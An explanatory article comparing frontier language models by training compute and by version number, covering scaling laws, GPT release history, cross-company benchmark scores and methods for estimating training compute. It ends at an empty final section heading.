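# Comparing frontier language models by training compute and by version number

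## The two measures and the terms needed to use them

Frontier language models are the most capable text-generating AI systems of their time. Observers rank them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training, or by version number, the number in its name, such as 4, 4.5 or 6.2. In OpenAI's GPT series the two rankings agreed for years, because each whole-number version used roughly 100 times more compute than the last. GPT-5 broke this pattern in 2025. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. The two measures therefore probably rank these models in opposite orders, and it is not obvious which model was the bigger step.

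### What a developer trains

A language model is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the model long sequences of them. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining is this procedure repeated over a huge body of web pages, books, news and computer code. Writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of current systems comes from this one simple process and that most other techniques only harness it.

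The usual score for the task is the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the value for that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens of a test text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely options at each token.

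Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text well but is not yet a very good assistant. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards is post-training. This includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly during the reinforcement learning stage. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

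Several released versions can share one base model, so a new name does not necessarily mean a new pretraining run. Epoch AI estimates that before late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so pretraining compute was close to the total.

### How to count the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. (Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which is a speed.) *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Compute therefore grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text.

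The totals are too large to picture. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a standard laptop would have to run for 30 million years to perform 10^27 FLOP, or about a trillion operations every second. Researchers therefore compare such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, three are a factor of 1,000, and a doubling is about 0.3 of an order. Orders of magnitude add where the factors multiply, so if one model uses ten times the compute of its predecessor and the next uses 100 times as much again, the total increase is three orders of magnitude.

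Training compute excludes the operations a trained model performs after release to answer users, including any long reasoning before the answer. These operations are called inference compute.

### Why researchers expected compute to track capability

Compute was an appealing measure partly because people could count it. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) named compute, data and algorithms as the three factors behind progress and chose compute as the easiest to quantify. They estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. It doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, or roughly 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Such steady growth makes compute attractive for comparing models, provided that it is related to how good they are.

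Kaplan and colleagues supplied that link in 2020. They trained many models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The exact shape of the network made little difference to the loss. Scale made a large one, and the relation was regular enough to write down:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens. The formula assumes a sensible choice of model size and plenty of data. It is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor multiplies the loss by the same fraction whatever the starting point, and C₀ cancels in the comparison. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, and 100 times multiplies it by 0.79. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

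Those returns are poor by most standards, but they were predictable. The pattern Kaplan and colleagues found held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and a developer could use it to estimate a larger model's performance before paying to train it. This is largely why people came to hear "ten times more compute" as a claim about quality.

The same paper gives two warnings. The first is that the trend has to level off, because no predictor can remove the real unpredictability of language. The paper's extrapolation has the law breaking down at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude. The second is that, as of 2020, it still needed investigation whether a lower loss would keep leading to better performance on useful tasks. The paper adds that smooth progress in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

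### The correction of 2022

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute must divide it between a bigger model and more text. The 2020 results favored spending most of it on a bigger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this advice to the finding that larger models are more sample-efficient, reaching a given loss with fewer tokens. A developer with ten times the compute was advised to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Developers largely followed this advice, building ever larger models but still training them on around 300 billion tokens.

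Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models. Parameters and tokens should grow equally, so a tenfold budget should buy about 3.2 times more of each. They gave two reasons for the disagreement. The earlier team had used one fixed training schedule for every model, so that a loss read off partway through a run looked worse than a run planned for that length would have reached. The earlier models were also mostly much smaller. The new loss formula has separate terms for size and data:

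L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

They tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the subjects. It also needed less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. The experiment was small, with only two models at that scale, but its result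 would be hard to explain if the advice were wrong.

The numbers in the formula were less reliable than the advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. The published fit implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had 20. The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give a best ratio of about 20.

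With these values the formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97. Because 1.82 of each figure is the floor, the gap is more significant than it looks beside the difference in exam scores. The floor also changes how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss. The table applies both laws to the same increases in compute. Its last two columns start from Chinchilla and increase parameters and tokens by the same factor.

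| Increase in compute | Loss remaining, Kaplan and colleagues | Loss remaining, Besiroglu and colleagues | Part above the floor remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 97% | 66% |
| 100 times | 79% | 96% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 94% | 29% |

The well-known 89% is therefore a poor guide for a model already close to the floor. A third of the avoidable error can disappear while the headline loss falls by less than 3%, so a reader who sees only the headline loss will think little has changed.

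*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, since different experimental conditions give different slopes. Both laws are best read as records of past results, because each team measured one family of methods on particular text and methods have since changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. To allow for better methods and data, researchers use the term algorithmic efficiency for how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over a stated reference method. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to do what the reference method did with 3 × 10^24,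 its effective compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Spending, capability and duty

People who compare two models may be asking how much the developer spent, how capable the models are, or how much responsibility the developer should bear. While compute, version numbers and capability rose together, one answer seemed to work for all three questions, but it no longer does.

The amount of compute used for a model depends on what is counted. In the strict sense, training compute covers a model's final training but not the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI thinks it likely that OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A developer may also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and it is a matter of choice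 whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

Capability is what the finished model can do. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with equal compute but differ in capability. Models with equal loss can also differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the loss is measured.

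What duties a developer should have is a policy question that no measurement can settle alone. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on a model's developer, such as testing or reporting. Its major practical advantage is that it can often be applied before a model exists to be tested, because developers often know their compute budget in advance, as Hoffmann and colleagues observed. Pachocki would prefer that developers use pretraining loss to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would commit not to pass an agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. On that view, the right duties depend partly on the state of oversight, which could improve or worsen even if the model stayed the same.

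A limit based on any single measure can also put a model on the wrong side. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Similarly, a threshold set between the training compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have covered the older GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, which Epoch AI judged better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

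## Reading what a version number says

Anyone can read a model's version number on the day of its release. Training compute is harder to find, because OpenAI stopped publishing the size and compute of its GPT models with GPT-4 in 2023. Readers have therefore often inferred compute from the version number. That was reasonable while a new whole number meant a new and much larger base model, but GPT-4 was the last release where that was clearly true.

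### The GPT series, release by release

A release can include a new base model, more post-training on an old one, or a change in the product around the models. The table lists the main change for each release. "Reported" marks a claim about a base model that does not come from OpenAI's release documents.

| Release | Date | Main change | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Larger model, more text | New |
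| GPT-3 | 2020 | Over 100 times as many parameters | New |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Post-training to follow instructions; used for the first ChatGPT | New, size unpublished |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Much larger training run | New, size unpublished |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Faster and cheaper; handles sound and images | Reported: smaller than GPT-4 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | OpenAI's largest model up to then | New, size unpublished |
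| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Further training of an older model | Reported: shared with GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | More post-training; a router between two models | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | 2025–2026 | Updates and product variants | Reported: none fully retrained |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Longer tasks with less human direction | Reported: new |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | OpenAI's top model before GPT-6 | Undisclosed |
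| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | "New generation", with work on every stage of training | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Further models under the same number | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Autumn 2026 | Lower cost | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Better results with fewer tokens | Undisclosed |

The version numbers become hard to interpret after GPT-4. GPT-4o kept the number 4 although it was a different model and probably a smaller one. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* repeats rumors that models like GPT-4o use as few as 60 billion parameters per token, compared with about 200 billion for GPT-4. GPT-4.1 came out two months after GPT-4.5, despite its lower number. Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI said in a 2025 interview that the standard-sized GPT-4.1 was made by changing the later stages of training on an older pretrained model.

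That older base model was probably GPT-4o's, and an experiment supports this. Researchers trained each of the two models on lists of numbers that the other had written, and each picked up the other's preferences for particular animals. This mostly doesn't happen between models with different base models.

OpenAI also had a second series, with names such as o1 and o3, for models that reason at length before answering. These had no GPT number, so anyone who follows only the GPT numbers would miss the large gain in capability from GPT-4o to o3.

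GPT-5 brought the two series together, and its number refers to a system of several models rather than a single model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a "unified system" with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them for each request. Smaller "mini" models take over when a user reaches a usage limit. The system replaced five models in ChatGPT: GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. The change was therefore much bigger for people who had only used GPT-4o than for people who already used o3.

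The point releases that followed were partly product changes. GPT-5.2, for example, came in Instant, Thinking and Pro versions, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, was the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a new whole number without fully retraining the base model, then released a fully retrained one as a point release. The report is second-hand and needs some caution, but it fits the unusually fast fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026.

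OpenAI says little about how it trained GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes data filtering and reinforcement learning in general terms, and gives no compute figure or base model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the training used more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Texas. Total training compute can't be calculated from that number without knowing how long the run lasted.

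Since GPT-6, OpenAI has added tier names such as Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna to its version numbers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. OpenAI does not update the tiers in step. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a GPT-6.1 Sol and a GPT-6.1 Terra between the two Astra releases. OpenAI compared the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra and the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. So "6.2" seems to mark the second release of Astra and the third of Sol.

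### The hundredfold rule and its half step

Transformer gives the same hundredfold increase in training compute per whole version number as Epoch AI. It calculates that a GPT-5 on this trend would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. That is enough to repeat GPT-2's whole training run a million times, since GPT-5 is three steps of 100 above GPT-2.

The rule is based on only three steps, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and the last relies on leaked data and outside estimates because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's compute. It described what OpenAI had done up to 2023 and did not commit the company to anything.

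A related rule is that each half step in version number, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, means ten times the training compute. Two half steps then multiply to the hundredfold increase of a full step. The usual source is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to GPT-4.5. He wrote in his launch notes, quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, that the model "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4".

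Other evidence points to the same figure. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a discussion in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described the team as "aiming for another 10x jump". He is an insider, but he was describing a goal, not a measurement. Interconnects reaches ten by assuming five times the parameters and twice the data, and says that no released numbers support the estimate. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* infers "possibly 10x" from a remark by OpenAI that every new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities. Ten times is a good working figure for GPT-4.5, but these are not four independent confirmations of it.

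Even where the half-step rule held, the difference could be hard for users to see. Karpathy recalled a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but clear-cut examples were hard to find.

The hundredfold rule failed with GPT-5. Under the rule, GPT-5 would have used 100 times the compute of GPT-4, or ten times that of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which would put it more than a factor of ten short. OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model gave better returns.

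Computing capacity was also an obstacle. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that releasing a hundredfold larger model every two years would be unrealistic because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. Releasing one every three years would require roughly fivefold annual growth, which might be feasible. GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5. At that pace, hundredfold steps would require capacity to grow about 70-fold a year. A company could manage one such step by starting from an unusually small model, but it could not keep doing so.

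The rule makes even less sense for smaller decimals. If an increase of 1 in the version number represents 100 times the training compute, an increase of 0.1 represents about 1.6 times. Nobody has shown that GPT-4.1 or GPT-6.2 was named on that basis, and GPT-4.1 probably shared its pretraining with GPT-4o.

### How a name is chosen

OpenAI's release notes don't explain how it chooses version numbers, so readers have to infer the reasons from events. Expectations seem to matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI, many people expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build it. In You's view, OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic. If both judgements are right, OpenAI chose the number after seeing the result. The training run was on the scale of a half step, but the model got a half-step name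 partly because it disappointed.

Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's Spud. In spring 2026, some observers expected it to be called GPT-6, but OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5. This is weaker evidence, because we can't tell from outsiders' guesses what OpenAI had planned.

Competition and timing, by contrast, encourage a company to use a big number soon. Transformer argues that OpenAI could have waited another year for a scaled-up GPT-5, but was under intense pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025. Before GPT-6, Constellation Research thought OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) presented the launch as an effort to regain the initiative. These journalists' readings of the market make it plausible that a deadline influenced the name, but they do not prove it.

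Price is the third consideration. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term. Lockwood's comparison gives 15 times for input and 10 times for output. At either price, GPT-4.5 would have been an awkward flagship. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for everyone who signed in to ChatGPT, including free users, and doing the same with a model like GPT-4.5 would have been very expensive.

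The tier names now carry much of this information. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Sol at $2 and $10. A reader who knows only that a model is "GPT-6.2" cannot tell which of the two it is.

### Comparing numbers across companies

Anthropic and Google separated the tier from the number earlier. Anthropic now puts the tier before the number, as in Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1. Google puts it after the number, as in Gemini 3.8 Flash, where Flash marks a fast and cheap model. The number can go up for one tier without changing for another. In 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet while Opus, its larger tier, remained at 3.

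A version number can also stay the same when the model changes. In October 2024, Anthropic released an improved model under the existing name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users started calling it 3.6 to tell the two apart, and You used this unofficial name when comparing it with GPT-4.5. Anthropic called its next Sonnet 3.7.

If version numbers meant the same thing everywhere, the model with the higher number would usually be more capable. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra has enough scores to check this roughly. The table shows six models' scores on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, and on two tests of practical computer work, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench.

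| Model | Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 74.1% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 67.4% | 55.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 69.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 | 73.8% | 19.1% |

These models form 11 pairs from different companies. The model with the higher version number scores higher in 5 of the 11 pairs on the index, 6 on DeepSWE and 8 on Terminal-Bench. That is 19 out of 33 comparisons, little better than chance. On the index, both OpenAI models score below all three Anthropic models despite having higher version numbers. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash has the second-highest score despite having the lowest version number.

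The sample is small, OpenAI selected the tests, and the only Google model is from a cheap tier. A better sample might produce a somewhat higher success rate, but there is no obvious reason to expect one, since the companies started numbering their models at different times and have never agreed on how big a step each new number should represent. Epoch AI says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 both used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4, so their version numbers do not track compute either.

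Version numbers are more useful for comparing models within one company's tier, but they aren't reliable even there. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5 on two of the three tests but lower on DeepSWE. A shared number is little help in comparing models from different tiers. Opus 5 is one point ahead of Fable 5 on the index, but on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scores 73.2% and Fable 5 scores 87.8%.

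### The case for version numbers

Version numbers have a practical advantage over training compute because readers know them as soon as a model is released. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's name, price and dozens of test scores were public, but its training compute was not. A journalist or customer who had to compare models that day could not wait for an outside estimate of its compute.

Version numbers also label the product people use. GPT-5 was at least two models and a router, so a compute figure for one of the models would leave out much of what a user received. Comparing by product name is sensible for a question such as "did ChatGPT get better in August 2025?"

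The best argument for taking a version number seriously is that it reflects the judgement of the developer, who knows more about the model than anyone else. OpenAI sees the pretraining loss, the failed experiments and the internal tests before it picks a name. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the model a "generational leap". This is also advertising. But OpenAI released its most expensive model as GPT-4.5 when the public had been waiting more than a year for GPT-5, which would be hard to explain if the numbers were only advertising.

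The evidence on GPT-6 Astra partly supports Brockman. Willison (2026) relays Artificial Analysis's finding that the model only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index. OpenAI reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of finding one's way in unfamiliar environments, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI changed two settings for the new model. It was also the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, where the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. The move to a new whole number therefore marked a real advance that the index alone did not show.

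### Objections

A version number has no unit. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, and the change from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 is unknown. We can tell from the version numbers that GPT-6 came after GPT-5, but we need another measure to tell whether that step was as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The developer's judgement is also partly commercial, and outsiders cannot separate the commercial reasons from the technical ones. A new whole number could reflect a better base model, pressure from a competitor, or both. This matters less to a customer choosing a product than to someone estimating how fast AI is advancing, who could easily mistake a company's release schedule for a trend in the technology.

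The model behind a name can change, too. OpenAI said at launch that it continuously trained GPT-5's router on signals such as users switching between models. A footnote to the GPT-6 Astra launch says that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the version in its other products. The system card warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from the scores published when those models came out. According to Keverenge, early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped tasks too soon, and OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers judged a different version from the one customers received under the same name.

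Finally, a newer model in a cheaper tier can overtake an older flagship. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol outscores GPT-6 Astra on the LifeVal evaluation at about one-seventh of the cost. A buyer might guess this from the decimal, but couldn't use the decimal to work out training compute. Sol could be a smaller model with better training, or it could share much with Astra.

These objections matter little for the ordinary use of a version number, which is to tell a newer product from an older one, but they nearly rule out using it as a stand-in for training compute after GPT-4.5.

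### Reading a release from its name and notes

A reader with only a model's name and release notes can still learn something by working in the following order, with GPT-6.2 Astra as the example.

1. Separate the number from the tier, and find the previous release in the same tier. Here that is GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Sol, even though 6.1 is the nearer number.
2. Check whether the name covers one model or several. Routers, "mini" versions and separate reasoning modes all mean that a test score may belong to only part of the product.
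3. Look for an explicit statement about pretraining or a new base model. Phrases such as "new generation" or "our most capable model" do not settle it. If the notes are silent, write "unknown", because a company may keep quiet about a new base model as well as an old one.
4. Compare the prices. A jump like GPT-4.5's suggests a much larger model. A fall is weaker evidence, since newer chips can make a large model cheaper to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's, which leaves its size open.
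5. Leave the compute blank unless the developer or an independent estimate supplies a figure. Do not fill it in with the hundredfold or tenfold rule.
6. Note the date and the exact version tested, in case the developer later changes the model without changing its name.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer and cheaper release in OpenAI's top tier. OpenAI says it does better than its predecessor, but its base model and training compute are unknown.

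## Estimating a model's training compute

Developers other than OpenAI also withhold their models' training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly AI survey, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that training compute is among the information developers disclose least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the drop may partly reflect new questions and newly added companies.

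Most compute figures for frontier models are therefore estimates by outsiders. The arithmetic is simple, but the two or three facts it requires are hard to find.

### From parameters and tokens

If the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text, the estimate takes one line. The rule of six FLOP per parameter for each token gives:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

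GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. If a developer trains a model on the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, favors this method over one based on hardware, which usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips worked. It also warns that some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two, so a reader who misses the difference will be off by a factor of two.

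The factor of six is an approximation. Epoch AI's guide includes a layer-by-layer count of 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP for the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The short formula, with all 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18. This is 38% too high, mainly because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, which turn tokens into numbers without any multiplication. These tables are a much smaller share of a frontier model, so the error mostly disappears.

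Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters, which are the ones a given token uses. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to about 36 trillion training tokens. Using all 235 billion parameters would give 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times that estimate.

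Ranking two models by total parameters can put them in the wrong order for training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters and its Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion, but both have 17 billion active parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick. Maverick took about half the compute because Meta trained it on fewer tokens.

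### From chips and time

Sometimes outsiders know more about the computers than about the model. In that case they can use:

training compute = chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum in the chip maker's specifications. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the chips reach during training. They fall short of the maximum because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% utilisation typical for large training runs.

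A training run might use 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, for 100 days at 35% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the total is 10^5 × 10^15 × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.35, or about 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It would be 2.6 × 10^26 at 30% utilisation and 4.3 × 10^26 at 50%.

The same calculation works for GPT-4. According to leaked details reported by Transformer, it was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. At 35% utilisation and 95 days, the total is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25. This doesn't independently confirm the figure, because Epoch AI's estimate also relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration.

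A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an online forum discussion, estimates GPT-4.5's training compute by assuming 100,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% utilisation. This gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP if OpenAI used 16-bit numbers and 6 × 10^26 if it used 8-bit ones. Not knowing the format can therefore put an estimate off by a factor of two, on top of any other errors. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

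The two methods roughly agreed in a 2018 OpenAI analysis. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and chip-time gave 5.0 × 10^17. For four other systems estimated both ways, the results differed by 9% to 41%. But the published papers gave the number of chips and days, which outsiders lack for a frontier model today. Even with those details, OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

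### From cost, buildings and test scores

A reported training cost can be used to estimate chip-time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates cost by multiplying the price per chip-hour by the number of chip-hours, so dividing a reported cost by the price gives the chip-hours. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $40 million at $2 per chip-hour, training took 20 million H100-hours, which at 35% utilisation comes to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. From the same comments, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is wide because the cost, price and utilisation are all uncertain.

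Estimating compute from a reported cost also depends on what that cost covers. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run used only $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. Treating the purchase price as rent would overestimate the compute twentyfold. Their cost estimates from rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those from depreciation and energy, so a developer that owns its chips probably gets more compute per dollar than rental prices suggest.

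For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre than about the model. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and it estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.0 × 10^26. Epoch AI made these estimates to work out the cost of the run, but they also give a useful range for its compute.

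When even this evidence is missing, researchers can work backwards from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Find where the undisclosed model's score falls on each curve, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results.

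Newer models perform better for the same compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

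Estimating compute from benchmark scores was probably less accurate for GPT-4.5. An older Epoch AI list included the model in a group estimated this way and put its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The current estimate is 3.8 × 10^26, about six times as high. GPT-4.5's scores were modest for the compute used to train it, so the method produced too low an estimate.

Compute estimates derived from a model's benchmark scores should never be used to argue that compute explains scores. On a plot of scores against compute, these models will land near the curve whatever their real compute was, because the estimates were read off that curve. Including them makes the relation look tighter than it is. Epoch AI tells users to leave such estimates out of this kind of analysis, and its database records the method behind each figure so that they can.

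GPT-5 outscores GPT-4.5, so estimating training compute from benchmark scores would give GPT-5 the higher figure. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and the estimate would hide that drop, which is what makes GPT-5 interesting. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on inference compute.

### Current estimates for named models

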